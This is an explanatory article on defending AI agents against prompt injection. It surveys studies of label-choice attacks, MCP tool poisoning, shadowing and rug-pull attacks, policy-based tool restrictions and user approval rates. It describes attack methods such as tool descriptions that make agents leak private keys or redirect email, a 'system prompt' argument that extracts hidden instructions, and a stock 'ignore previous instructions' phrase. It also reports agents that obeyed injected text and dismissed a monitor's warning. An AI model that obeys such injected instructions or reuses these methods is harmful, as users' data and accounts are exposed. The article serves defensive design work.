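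The number of bits also doesn't measure how much harm a value can do. A boolean field called "approve_payment" carries one bit but may release €50,000, while a 200-character note that only the user will read carries over a thousand bits and may be harmless. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* argues that a policy may let a boolean from untrusted content affect a consequential action, because the attacker's influence is limited to one bit. That seems reasonable for its own example, in which the boolean records whether an email contains a request for a meeting. The same reasoning would be poor for the payment, because one bit is all the attacker needs. The designer has to consider what would happen under the worst permitted value of each field.

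Sometimes the designer can remove a field. OpenAI's guide advises developers not to make the model fill in arguments that the program already knows. For example, if the user has picked an order from a menu, the refund tool can take no arguments and ordinary code can supply the order number. OpenAI presents this as a way to avoid mistakes, but it also prevents an attacker from using injected text to select a different order. The attacker can still try to influence whether the agent calls the tool, which is again a one-bit choice.

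### Attacks on a choice of labels

Some experiments have tested how often an attacker can control such a choice. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) studied models that help security teams sort log entries, the records of traffic to an organisation's servers. An intruder writes part of these entries by sending the traffic. Pandey and Bhujang added false notes from someone in authority to 120 malicious entries, such as a note from an administrator who had supposedly approved the entry.

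With a basic prompt, GPT-4o-mini labelled 68% of the entries benign. Marking each field and warning the model that the contents were untrusted cut this to 15%. When Pandey and Bhujang also restricted the output to fixed labels, the figure rose to 33%. They suggest that the narrower choice led the model to answer "benign" more often, though they did not test this explanation separately. Restricting the output did help when the task was to write a summary. A forged closing tag followed by a false verdict succeeded in 75% of cases with the marked fields and in 38% when the model also had to use a template. These results cover only one older model, but they show that attacks can still succeed often when the model must choose from a short list of labels.

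Jev, a model TypeSafe AI released in early access on September 15, 2026, takes the restriction further by not writing text. It reads data and a question, and for one type of question it picks from options the developer has named and reports a probability for each. In a customer-support example relayed in AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026), Jev estimates whether a customer is asking for a refund, while ordinary code checks whether the customer is eligible and applies the refund limit.

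In *Decision Hijacking*, Wu and Lim (2026) tested whether prompt injection works on such a model. They turned InjecAgent's 510 direct-harm cases into choices between declared actions. Jev received the user's request, the actions taken so far and the latest tool result, part of which the attacker had written. It then had to choose between finishing the task, using the user's tool again and using the tool the attacker wanted.

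In Wu and Lim's notation, s is everything Jev reads about the situation, A is the set of available actions, and p(a | s, A) is the probability Jev gives to action a. The attack changes the text in the tool result, which replaces s with s′ but leaves A unchanged. The probabilities therefore shift from p(a | s, A) to p(a | s′, A). This shift cannot produce an undeclared action, but it can move enough probability from a safe action to a harmful one that Jev selects the harmful one.

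The original attack text raised the probability of the attacker's action by 0.043 on average, and Jev selected that action in 9 of the 510 cases, or 1.8%. Offering eight options instead of three made little difference. Adding the phrase that tells the model to ignore all previous instructions reduced successful attacks to zero, although the same phrase had doubled the success rate against InjecAgent's GPT-4 agent with a ReAct prompt. Wu and Lim tested the parts of the phrase separately and found that most of the reduction came from the words about ignoring instructions, but the tests don't show why Jev reacts this way.

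Jev's reported probabilities can also help an attacker, because they show whether a new wording is getting closer to success. Wu and Lim gave a simple search program 24 attempts at rewriting each attack. It kept a new version only if the probability of the attacker's action rose by at least 0.01. The highest probability it found for each attack averaged 0.084, about twice the starting value. To avoid counting chance successes, Wu and Lim then ran each final attack five more times and required at least three successes. By this standard, the success rate rose from 1.8% to 3.5%, or from 9 cases to 18.

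This was a weak adaptive attack. The program could choose only from 72 combinations of fixed prefixes, suffixes and repetitions, whereas the attackers in Nasr and colleagues' tests could write new text. A determined attacker might do considerably better than 3.5%.

### Why small margins matter

The successes were spread very unevenly. Wu and Lim define a decision's margin as the probability of the safe actions minus that of the attacker's action, measured under the original attack. If these probabilities are 0.50 and 0.45, a small shift will change the outcome, whereas 0.90 and 0.05 would require a much larger one.

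The attack succeeded in all 13 cases with a margin of 0.1 or less, but most of these had already succeeded before the search began. Among cases with larger margins, the amount of text the attacker controlled seemed to matter. The attack succeeded in 1 of 468 such cases when the malicious text was inside a longer tool result, and in 4 of 29 when it made up most of the result. In those four, the attacker had written at least 85% of the result.

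A developer could use this by testing which decisions are close and keeping a stranger's text from dominating the input. But Wu and Lim looked for these patterns after the experiment, and the successful attacks come mostly from one attacker goal (dispatching emergency services) and one user request. The patterns could be quite different in other tasks.

Jev's 1.8% attack success rate is not directly comparable with the higher rates that Zhan and colleagues measured for ReAct agents, and Wu and Lim explicitly decline to rank Jev against generative models. They ran no generative model on their rebuilt cases. The original agents had to write a whole call, while Jev only had to pick an option, and the attack text was written for generative models. Wu and Lim also counted an attack as successful as soon as Jev selected the attacker's tool, even if the tool could not have run without an earlier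 step.

Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) later gave three language models and two decision models the same task, sorting news articles into four topics, in *Confidence scores often separate but do not reliably block prompt-injection hijacks*. One attack added a note claiming that editors had verified a false topic. A second version also said that topic was certain and asked for it to be given full probability. The table gives the share of articles that each attack moved to the attacker's topic in the larger of two runs, excluding articles the model had already placed there.

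| Model | Kind | Plain note | Note claiming certainty |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| gpt-6-luna | Language model | 65% | 100% |
| Kimi-K3 | Language model | 31% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | Language model | 30% | 100% |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | Decision model | 1% | 75% |
| Jev 1.14 | Decision model | 10% | 16% |

Jev was again hard to manipulate, at least with these two notes. Being limited to a list of choices probably isn't what protects Jev, because all five models had the same four topics to choose from, and Microsoft-Decision-1 looked even more resistant until the attacker added one sentence.

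Sending decisions with small margins to a person would catch some of these attacks but miss many. Yao, Zhou and colleagues set an alarm for uncertain decisions that would go off for about 5% of normal articles. On the language models, it missed between 36% and 54% of the successful attacks that used the plain note, and at least 95% of those that used the note claiming certainty. On Jev, it missed 37 of the 63 successful attacks that used the note claiming certainty. An attacker who can push a decision over the boundary can often push it well past, even without access to the model's scores.

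Putting explicit rules in the system message, with markers around the article to show that it was only data, cut the second note's success rate against the language models to between 1% and 3%. When the same rules came after the question instead, the note still succeeded 33% of the time on one of the models, although the permitted answers had not changed.

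## Can tool descriptions and tool results carry an attack?

A tool schema limits what a model can write, but the model also reads it. The send_email schema describes the tool in a sentence, and its argument names are ordinary words. If the schema comes from an outside server, an outsider has written part of the prompt before the agent opens its first email.

### What an MCP server sends

Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024 (Granados, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, 2026). The part of its specification that covers tools, *Tools* (2026), describes what a server supplies. The client, the part of the harness that communicates with servers, requests a list of tools. The server returns a definition of each one, with a name, a description and a schema for the arguments. A definition may also include a schema for the results and annotations about how the tool behaves. When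 the model calls a tool, the server runs its own code and returns the result.

Tool definitions and tool results both enter the prompt, so whoever runs the server controls part of what the model reads. They can also change the list of tools later. The server should notify clients that have subscribed to such changes, but a malicious server can skip the notification. The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol (2026) also lets clients reuse a stored list for as long as the server permits.

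Clients must treat annotations as untrusted unless they trust the server. In a March 2026 post, the Model Context Protocol (2026) maintainers call this a compromise in which every annotation is a hint and each client decides how much weight to give it. A tool marked as read-only may still delete files. A cautious client can ignore annotations but not descriptions, because the model needs their explanation of what each tool does.

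### Poisoning, shadowing and changes after approval

Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) describes three ways to exploit tool definitions. In one, tool poisoning, the attacker puts malicious instructions in a tool's description. Invariant Labs built a tool that added two numbers but also took a string argument called "sidenote". According to the description, the tool would fail unless the model first read the user's private login key and put it in that argument. The coding agent Cursor did so. It asked the user to approve the call, but the approval window did not show the full arguments, so the user could not see the key. The call also matched the tool's schema, which required two numbers and a string.

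In tool shadowing, the description of one tool changes how the model uses another. Invariant Labs connected Cursor to a trusted email tool and a malicious tool for adding numbers. The malicious tool's description claimed that all emails had to go to a certain address to prevent technical problems. Cursor then sent the user's emails to that address, even when the user had named a different recipient. The attack doesn't require the agent to call the malicious tool. A description like this could redirect the schedule meant for John Doe without tampering with the calendar or email tool.

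In the third attack, often called a "rug pull", the server offers a harmless definition when the user approves the tool and replaces it later. Combined with shadowing, this can make the agent appear in the log to have used only trusted tools. Willison connects these attacks to the confused deputy problem, because language models "will trust anything that can send them convincing sounding tokens".

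Yang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *MCPSECBENCH*, tried each attack 15 times on Claude Desktop with Opus 4.5, on OpenAI's platform with GPT-4.1, and on Cursor. Tool poisoning succeeded every time on all three. Changing a tool after it had been approved succeeded in 73.3% to 93.3% of attempts. Claude Desktop refused every direct request in the user's message to reveal a credential, but that resistance did not extend to poisoned tools.

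Shadowing succeeded less often, in 6.7% to 53.3% of attempts. Cursor had the lowest rate, but only because it restricted repeated or consecutive tool calls within a turn. In this test, the malicious tool had to run after a trusted tool and alter that tool's output. Cursor's restriction would not have stopped the email attack, which works without the malicious tool running.

A tool definition can also cause harm without containing an instruction. Xie and colleagues gave a tool an argument described only as "system prompt". Models that refused direct requests to reveal their hidden instructions often copied them into this argument, apparently because they treated it as an ordinary field to fill in. The method recovered more of the hidden text than earlier attacks in 18 of 25 agent-model combinations. A classifier trained to detect prompt injection understandably labelled the definition benign,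 since it contains no command.

### Is MCP riskier than ordinary function calling?

Two studies seem to disagree about whether function calling or MCP is more exposed to attack. Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging AI and Software Security*, ran 3,250 attack scenarios on seven models and found function calling more exposed. Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Breaking the Protocol*, ran 847 scenarios on three models and found MCP about twice as exposed. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

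| Study | Attacks counted | Function calling | MCP |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Gasmi and colleagues | All | 73.5% | 62.59% |
| Gasmi and colleagues | Aimed at the surrounding software | 87.98% | 57% |
| Gasmi and colleagues | Aimed at the model | 59% | 68.28% |
| Maloyan and Namiot | All | 26.4% | 52.8% |
| Maloyan and Namiot | Injection through stored data | 31.2% | 47.8% |
| Maloyan and Namiot | Manipulated tool results | 28.4% | 52.1% |
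| Maloyan and Namiot | Spread from one server to another | 19.7% | 61.3% |

Most of the disagreement comes from different definitions of an attack. Gasmi and colleagues include using malformed JSON to add arguments to a call, intercepting traffic between the agent and its tools, and inserting unauthorised tools. These attacks usually require much more access than planting text in a document. Function calling did badly against them partly because its tool definitions travel inside the request to the model's provider, so an attacker who intercepts the request can add a tool. Under MCP, the attacker had to compromise the server instead. Some scenarios also put the attack in the user's own message, which isn't untrusted content for an email assistant.

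The overall figures are close to simple averages of the two categories, so they depend on the mix of attacks. If w is the share of attacks aimed at the surrounding software, the two designs are equally exposed when

87.98w + 59(1 − w) = 57w + 68.28(1 − w),

which gives w ≈ 0.23. With a smaller share than this, MCP would have had the higher overall rate.

Maloyan and Namiot count only attacks that reach the model through content or a malicious server. They compare MCP with a baseline that calls the same tools directly, using the same attack text. The two studies therefore agree that MCP did worse against attacks aimed at the model, by about 9 percentage points in one and 26 in the other.

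The larger gap is hard to explain. A protocol can affect a model's choices only through the text that reaches its prompt. If the calendar tool returns the same poisoned entry under both designs, and the rest of the prompt is identical, the protocol cannot affect what the model does with it. Maloyan and Namiot report holding the tools, attack text and prompting constant, but the gap for manipulated tool results suggests that some difference in the prompts remained. One type of attack had no baseline. It used sampling, an MCP feature that lets a server request text from the client's model, and succeeded 67.2% of the time. But sampling doesn't account for the gap, since the other three types average 53.7% under MCP.

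Gasmi and colleagues report inconsistent results for simple attacks. They give 56% for function calling and 60% for MCP in one passage, but 45.3% and 38.7% in another, which reverses the order. Both studies also used models that are now old, and Maloyan and Namiot analysed the first version of the protocol.

Developers rarely have to choose between MCP and function calling, because a harness usually presents MCP tools to the model as functions. They have more control over who writes the tool definitions and how many servers share a prompt. In Maloyan and Namiot's tests, attacks from one compromised server succeeded 47.8% of the time when it was the only server connected, and 78.3% of the time when four others were also connected.

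### Showing the model only tool names

Xie and colleagues used a two-part attack to run commands on coding agents. The tool's description led the agent to call the tool as a setup step, although the user had only asked for a maze game. The tool's result then contained an instruction to download and run a script. The agent Cline, running Claude Sonnet 4, ran the command every time with this split version, but never in 10 attempts when the description contained all of the malicious text.

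Later releases of Cursor and Claude Code put only tool names in the prompt instead of full descriptions. Xie and colleagues repeated the attack on these releases and on new releases of two agents without this change. The table shows how many of 10 attempts succeeded.

| Agent | Change in new release | Sonnet 4, old → new | Sonnet 4.5, old → new |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Cursor | Names only | 10 → 1 | 10 → 2 |
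| Claude Code | Names only | 6 → 0 | 7 → 0 |
| Cline | Still shows descriptions | 10 → 9 | 10 → 10 |
| Windsurf | Still shows descriptions | 6 → 5 | 9 → 10 |

The new releases may have differed in other ways, and 10 attempts is a small sample. Still, the models were the same and the attack kept working on the agents that showed descriptions, so hiding the descriptions probably explains most of the difference.

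Xie and colleagues call this separation the decisive layer of defence, but with newer models, either the model or the interface could be enough to stop this particular attack. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 never ran the command, even on Cline and Windsurf. Gemini 3.1 Pro ran it every time on both of those agents and in 3 of 10 attempts on Cursor.

An attacker who knows that the agent shows the model only tool names can put instructions in a name. MCP recommends a limit of 128 characters, which is more than enough for "run_this_before_any_other_tool". Yang and colleagues found that a malicious tool with nearly the same name as a trusted one deceived all three platforms every time. Hiding descriptions could make such confusion worse, since the model has less information to distinguish the tools. The model must also be given instructions for using a tool at some point, and hiding the tool's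 description doesn't keep malicious text out of its results.

As another safeguard, the older version of Claude Code used a second model to check each command, and this model correctly flagged the malicious one as an injection. But the harness passed the warning to the main model only as advice, and the main model, already misled by the tool, dismissed it as a false alarm. If the harness had blocked the command itself, the main model could not have overridden the warning.

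### Pinning definitions and separating servers

Invariant Labs recommends pinning tools with a hash, a short fingerprint that software computes from a text and that changes if anyone edits the text. A harness could do this as follows:

1. When the user approves a tool, it computes a hash of the tool's name, description and schemas, and stores it.
2. Whenever it fetches the tool list again, it computes the hash of the new definition and compares the two.
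3. If they differ, it withholds the tool from the model until someone has reviewed the change.

Pinning a tool's definition catches later changes even if the server sends no notice of them. But if the description was already malicious when the user approved it, pinning only preserves the malicious version. Maloyan and Namiot acknowledge the same weakness in their scheme, which pins a server's credentials. A scanner might catch a malicious definition before approval. Two scanners flagged the attack by Xie and colleagues on all six agents, but nobody had tried to disguise it.

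A hash of a tool's definition doesn't cover the code behind it, so the server can leave the description unchanged and start returning malicious results. Honest developers also change descriptions, and users who are often warned about changes may approve them without reading them.

Separating servers limits what one malicious server can do to the others. Maloyan and Namiot measured both the protection and its cost:

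| Rule for data passing between servers | Attack success | Tasks completed |
|---|---:|---:|
| No restriction | 61.3% | 94.2% |
| Ask the user each time | 31.7% | 87.4% |
| Block it | 8.7% | 61.8% |

Blocking the flow of data prevents the agent from completing about a third of the tasks, because many legitimate requests need that flow. For example, an agent might have to read a settings file through one server and then query a database through another. Asking the user prevents far fewer tasks from being completed, but the measured protection depends on users reading each request carefully. Writing the rule in the system prompt without enforcing it reduced attack success only from 61.3% to 47.2%.

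Maloyan and Namiot also propose AttestMCP, an extension to the protocol that adds signed certificates and labels showing where each message came from. It reduced the overall attack success rate from 52.8% to 12.4%. By default, AttestMCP is supposed to ask the user about data passing between servers, yet the reported success rate for attacks across servers is 8.7%, the same as when such data is fully blocked. AttestMCP may therefore prevent more tasks from being completed than the paper suggests.

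In Invariant Labs' email attack, the malicious server's description only had to be in the prompt when the model wrote the email. The server never had to return a result, so a harness that checks whether one server's results end up in another server's arguments would miss the attack. The harness also needs to keep untrusted descriptions out of the prompt in which the model uses trusted tools.

### Does the format of a result protect the model?

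*ToolHazard* found that attacks succeeded less often in JSON and YAML than in free text. It used 87 long tasks in 28 simulated environments and placed malicious text where the agent would read it during the task. However, it wrapped this text in only six fixed templates and did not adapt any of them to the format of the tool result.

Attack success depended heavily on the template. Against GPT-5, attacks succeeded 1.18% of the time with a template common in older benchmarks and 59.14% with another. Attacks also worked better near the end of a tool's result and early in a task. An attacker who can vary the wording and position may therefore make up for any drop in success caused by JSON.

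Attackers could also imitate the format. A calendar entry might contain punctuation that looks like the end of one record, followed by a fake message from the harness. The forged closing tags in Pandey and Bhujang's log entries worked this way, and Nasr and colleagues broke spotlighting, which also relies on marking untrusted text. ToolHazard doesn't test an attack optimised against JSON, but given these results, formatting alone probably wouldn't stop such an attack.

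Restricting the type of each value is more reliable than changing the format around it. ToolHazard's attack generator skipped fields such as IDs and timestamps and looked for free text, where it could place instructions. An MCP server can declare the type of each value in an output schema. In one of the specification's examples, a weather tool returns the temperature and humidity as numbers and the conditions as a string. If the harness validates the result, an attacker cannot put a sentence in the temperature field, but can still put one in the conditions field unless the designer replaces the string with a fixed list such as "sunny", "cloudy" and "rain". Fewer of a calendar tool's fields can be restricted this way because people need to write their own titles and descriptions.

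The Model Context Protocol (MCP) requires servers to follow any output schema they declare, but only recommends that clients check results against it. The schema may also permit almost anything. According to the July 2026 changelog, a structured result can now be any JSON value, including a plain string (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

For compatibility with older clients, a tool that returns a structured result should also return it as text, but the output schema covers only the structured copy. If the harness validates the structured copy and then puts the text in the prompt, the model receives unchecked content. Discarding the server's text and building the prompt from the validated values would be safer.

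A valid identifier can still refer to the wrong object. The specification suggests that a server keep track of something like a shopping basket by returning an identifier for the model to use in later calls. Malicious text elsewhere in the prompt could persuade the model to use a different basket's identifier, which would have the right type and format. The specification warns that on servers that require a login, such an identifier is "a name, not a capability", so the server has to check on every call whether the caller may use that basket.

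## What is gained by limiting what each call can do?

A server that checks who owns a shopping basket can keep an agent out of other people's baskets, but it can't stop a hijacked agent from misusing its own user's basket. Designers can reduce this risk by applying the principle of least privilege to the tool list, giving the agent tools that do less.

### Four versions of one email tool

One way to compare such designs is to assume the attacker controls every choice the model makes, then see what harm is still possible. In each row below, the model can search the user's inbox and calendar, and only the email tool differs.

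| Tool | What a fully hijacked model could still do | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|
| `send_email(to, body)` | Send anything it can read to anyone, and write to anyone in the user's name | Nothing |
| `email_contact(contact, body)` | Deceive any contact in the user's name, and leak data to a contact who is the attacker | Writing to new people |
| `reply_in_thread(body)` | Deceive everyone in the thread, and leak data to the attacker if the attacker is in it | Starting a conversation |
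| `save_draft(to, body)` | Prepare a misleading or misaddressed message that the user may send | Sending without the user |

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider a rule similar to `email_contact`, under which the assistant may write freely to anyone in the user's organisation. This would keep data inside the organisation, but an attacker could still make the assistant ask a coworker to approve a security-sensitive action or ignore an alert. Restricting email to a contact list is also weaker if the mail program saves every sender as a contact, because an attacker can then join the list by sending one email.

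The safety of `reply_in_thread` depends on who is in the thread. The harness should use the thread the user has open, because a hijacked model could otherwise choose one of the attacker's. In a thread with John Doe alone, the attacker can do no more than mislead John, but every reply in a thread the attacker started goes to the attacker. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an email with a hidden instruction to search for sensitive information and encode it in the reply as non-printing characters, which the user would not see.

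With `save_draft`, nothing leaves the mailbox until the user presses send. But the user asked for the draft and expects to send it, so they could easily miss a small change to an address or a link.

Each restriction also prevents some legitimate tasks. An assistant with only `reply_in_thread` can't send the schedule to John unless the user is already reading a message from him. A designer can offer several narrow tools instead of one broad tool, but a hijacked model can use all of them.

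### Fixed operations with hidden results

The action-selector pattern restricts the model more than narrow tools alone do. The model chooses one or more operations from a fixed list to carry out the user's request, and the harness runs them without returning the results to the model. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a customer-service chatbot that can fetch a link to the customer's last order, or send them to the settings page for passwords or payment details. Some operations can be templates with gaps for the model to fill, such as a database query with a place for a product name.

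This design resists injection because tool results don't feed into the model's next decision. Suppose the calendar assistant has an operation called `send_today_to_boss`. The model selects it after reading only the user's request. Ordinary code then reads the calendar, formats the entries and sends them to John's stored address. The email may include the "Budget review" entry and the instructions in it, but the model never reads the entry and makes no further choices.

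The agent needs both the fixed list of operations and the hidden results. If the harness returned the calendar entries to the model, the attacker could use them to influence which operation the model chose next. If the model could write any shell command, it could be manipulated even with the results hidden, because users sometimes paste text from a stranger into their requests. With both restrictions, pasted instructions can at worst trigger the wrong operation from the list. This may be harmless if the operation opens a settings page, but not if it cancels an order.

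The pattern rules out any task in which the agent has to read something before deciding what to do. The agent can't summarise an inbox, answer a question about a document or find the tax-related files in a folder. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that, for a file assistant, most of the work would go into writing the predefined commands, and the user would lose most of the benefit of a language model. The agent also has to refuse reasonable requests that the developers didn't foresee.

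### Committing to a set of tools

Tool filtering is less restrictive. Before the agent reads any untrusted content, a model selects the tools the user's request needs, and the harness removes the rest. For a request to summarise emails, the harness might keep only the tool for reading them. The agent can then read tool results and choose freely among the remaining tools.

In the original AgentDojo tests, filtering reduced the attack success rate on GPT-4o to 7.5%. Debenedetti and colleagues explain that many user tasks only needed to read data, while the attacks needed to change or send something. But in 17% of the test cases, the tools needed for the user's task were also enough to carry out the attack. In the calendar task, filtering would remove the inbox search, which would protect the security code, but the attacker could still redirect the schedule to a stranger.

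In *ToolFence*, Li, Cao and Xiao (2026) separated 524 AgentDojo cases in which the attack required a different tool from the user's task from 85 in which it reused the same tool with different arguments, such as another bank account for a payment. Tool filtering was much weaker against attacks that reused the permitted tool. On Qwen3-max, it reduced the overall attack success rate from 21.2% to 1.5%, but it also reduced benign utility from 66.3% to 48.3%.

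Tool filtering makes an agent fail more tasks when it can't know at the start which tools it will need. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentDyn* that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks require the agent to change its plan as it learns more. They built 60 tasks that all require this and that include helpful instructions in the data, such as a checkout page that tells the agent to log in first. With tool filtering, GPT-4o completed only 8.33% of these tasks.

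Debenedetti and colleagues also describe an attack that works across several requests. If the harness keeps old tool results in the prompt, an injected instruction can tell the agent to wait until the user asks for something that requires the right tool. The harness can prevent this by starting each task with a fresh context, though the agent then loses useful information from earlier tasks.

An easier alternative is to block only the tools that look dangerous, but this can leave private data exposed. *NetInjectBench* (2026) tested agents that manage computer networks, using an allow-list that blocked the tool for changing high-impact settings. Attacks seeking sensitive information still succeeded every time, as they did with no defence, because the agent could read the network's layout. A stricter gate that also checked reads stopped all the attacks in the test.

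### Rules for tools and their arguments

A policy can also restrict the arguments of each permitted tool. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a system that writes such a policy for each task and checks every call against it. In their example, the user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in a certain email. The list asks for a summary of the user's recent emails on the messaging service Slack, where the user's name is "alice". By the time the agent is ready to post the summary, its policy contains these rules, written here in a simplified notation:

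```text
allow search_emails   when sender == "alice@gmail.com"
                      and subject == "TODOs for the week"
allow get_slack_info
allow read_emails     when recent == 20
allow send_slack_msg  when to == "alice"
```

Rules can also use numerical limits, lists of permitted values and text patterns, and a "forbid" rule can block particular calls. When the model proposes a call, Progent does the following:

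1. It collects the rules for that tool and puts any forbid rules first.
2. It inserts the call's actual arguments into the conditions of each rule.
3. It applies the first rule whose conditions are true, which either allows or blocks the call.
4. If no rule applies, it blocks the call.

One of the 20 emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to eve@evil.com. If the model obeys and calls `send_email`, Progent finds no rule for that tool and returns an error suggesting that the model try something else. The model can then post the summary to "alice" and finish the task. The check doesn't use a language model, so persuasive wording in an email can't affect it.

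With GPT-4o as the agent, Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0% and kept benign utility about the same. On another benchmark, Agent Security Bench (ASB), the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools.

Argument checks are easy to write badly. Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, tested four levels of checking against 33 variants of harmful calls. The variants included a second recipient hidden in a list, a web address that resembled an approved one, and a file path that led outside the permitted folder.

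| What the harness checks | Harmful variants allowed |
|---|---:|
| Tool name only | 27 of 33 |
| Arguments, with simple rules | 18 of 33 |
| Arguments, with hardened rules | 6 of 33 |
| Arguments against the specific task, plus a rule for confidential data | 1 of 33 |

The simple and hardened rules performed equally well until the attacker began varying the arguments, so a test with fixed attacks would have missed the difference. Aljumaily and colleagues also ran the strictest check with two small, old open models, using fixed attacks. Qwen2.5-7B proposed the attacker's call in 84% of attack episodes, and the check let an attack through in 7.7%. For the 1.5B version, the figures were 64% and 1.3%.

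### Who writes the policy?

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantees depend on the rules it enforces being correct and complete, and that people make mistakes when writing rules by hand. An organisation can write a few permanent rules, such as a ban on sending customer records outside the company, but nobody can write a policy in advance for every request a user might make.

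Progent therefore has a language model write the first policy from the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent reads any untrusted content. With this policy fixed for the whole task, the attack success rate on AgentDojo already fell to 2.5%. But in the to-do example, the first policy allows only the email search, because the request doesn't mention Slack. The agent needs more permissions to finish, and it learns which ones from an email.

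After some tool calls, the model proposes an updated policy. It first decides whether an update is needed without seeing the tool's result, then reads the result to write the update. An attacker could use that result to ask for more permissions, so Progent compares the two policies. If A(P) is the set of all calls that policy P allows, an update from P to P′ is a narrowing when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

Progent uses an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, to check whether an updated policy allows any call that the current policy does not. If it doesn't, the update is a narrowing, and Progent applies it automatically. Otherwise the update is an expansion, and Progent asks for approval. For example, adding the condition that Slack messages must go to "alice" is a narrowing, while adding a rule that allows `send_email` is an expansion.

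The solver can detect that a policy allows more than before, but it can't determine whether the user would want the change. Narrowing a policy can also cause harm. Suppose the policy allows Slack messages to anyone, and an attacker has tampered with the result that gives the user's Slack name. The model might then restrict messages to the attacker's account. The solver would accept the change because it allows no new calls, but Progent would now block messages to the user while still allowing them to the attacker.

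The headline result of 1.0% also provides little evidence about the protection from approvals, because Shi and colleagues set Progent to approve every expansion automatically, to represent a careless user. The result therefore mainly measures how well GPT-4o wrote policies, even after reading malicious text. Denying every expansion lowered the attack success rate slightly further, and careful human review reduced it to zero. Three adaptive attacks, including one with an instruction to allow all tools when updating the policy, raised the rate only slightly.

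The evidence from ToolFence is less reassuring. It also writes permissions from the user's request, but a separate model reviews any that are missing. Without this review, a Llama 3.3 agent under attack on ASB completed 35.8% of its tasks, down from 44.3%. But attackers can exploit the review by spreading instructions across several records until a harmful action looks like a necessary step. Li, Cao and Xiao report that the reviewer sometimes granted overly broad permissions in such cases. Against long attacks of this kind on Qwen3-max, ToolFence reduced the attack success rate from 76.3% to 29.4%, which was the lowest of the defences tested but still high.

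Precise policies are hardest to write for open-ended requests. Ma and colleagues classified the 60 AgentDyn tasks and found that the request fully specified the necessary actions and arguments in only 18. Another 30 left some arguments open, and 12 left the actions open. Li, Wen and colleagues found that Progent's usefulness dropped sharply on this benchmark, and they attribute the drop to the difficulty of writing accurate rules for larger sets of tools. AgentDyn averages 33 tools per task, compared with about 20 in AgentDojo.

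Progent's approach also seems to suit typed tools much better than shell commands. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted Progent's rules to a coding agent that writes free-form commands. The adaptation cut a measure of usefulness by 64% to 75% on three of the four models with usefulness data, and the attack success rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 6.5% to 27.1%. These results apply only to that adaptation, but a shell command has no separate recipient or amount field for a policy to check.

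### Attacks that use only permitted calls

Two permitted calls can do harm together. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a file assistant that may use only `find`, to search for files, and `mv`, to move them. An attacker can make it find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive. The assistant needs both commands to tidy a folder, and a rule that checks one command at a time may allow each of them. *AgentLAB* (2026) includes similar attacks built from tool calls that look harmless individually.

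A policy can prevent some combinations by restricting arguments, for example by allowing `mv` to move files only within one folder. It can also take earlier calls into account. The strictest check in Aljumaily and colleagues' test forbids sending confidential data out, so whether the agent may send a message depends on the message's contents as well as its recipient.

Other attacks need only one permitted call with changed arguments. ToolFence tries to prevent these by recording where each sensitive value must come from. If the user asks to pay $100 to BillPay, the harness permits one payment of that amount to that recipient and rejects the same payment to anyone else. If the user instead refers to a bill, the recipient must come from that bill, not from another message. When Li, Cao and Xiao removed these checks, the attack success rate for the Llama agent on ASB rose from 5.1% to 24.0%.

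Even exact checks can't correct a request that is already wrong. In a separate test of ToolFence's permission rules, all five unauthorised calls that got past the full set of checks came from one AgentDojo task. In that task, the user's own request gave the attacker's account as a new landlord's, so the payment matched the user's instructions.

Free text is harder to check. In Aljumaily and colleagues' simulation of a fully compromised model, the strictest check still allowed an attack in 23.1% of episodes. The remaining attacks included an authorised report with false contents and an authorised email with a phishing link, which no rule about recipients or file names would catch. The average harm was 0.69 out of 10, but the scale rates actions by tool, not content, so a false report scores 3 even if it leads to a disastrous decision.

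Recommendations have a similar problem. Two attacks in AgentDojo try to make an AI travel agent choose a different but legitimate hotel. Shi and colleagues left both out of their tests because Progent isn't designed to stop attacks that stay within the permissions a task requires. They argue that an attacker who controls a hotel's listing could falsify it and fool a person too. False facts could fool a person, but a person would ignore a sentence telling an AI assistant to always pick that hotel.

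### Asking the user

Designers often deal with these remaining risks by asking the user to confirm important actions. For the calendar task, the harness could show the finished email and wait for approval. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think this would stop many attacks if the user is vigilant, since the user knows who should receive the schedule. Checking the email would be harder over a voice interface, and even a careful reader would miss data hidden in non-printing characters.

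Users approve almost every action a coding agent asks permission for. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users of its coding agent accepted 93% of permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the figure at 97%. Most of the commands were probably safe, so these rates don't prove that users are careless. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep working rather than growing trust in the agent.

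An experiment by Anthropic provides stronger evidence. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual, and Anthropic was arguing for a product that replaces these prompts. But the decline within sessions is consistent with approval fatigue.

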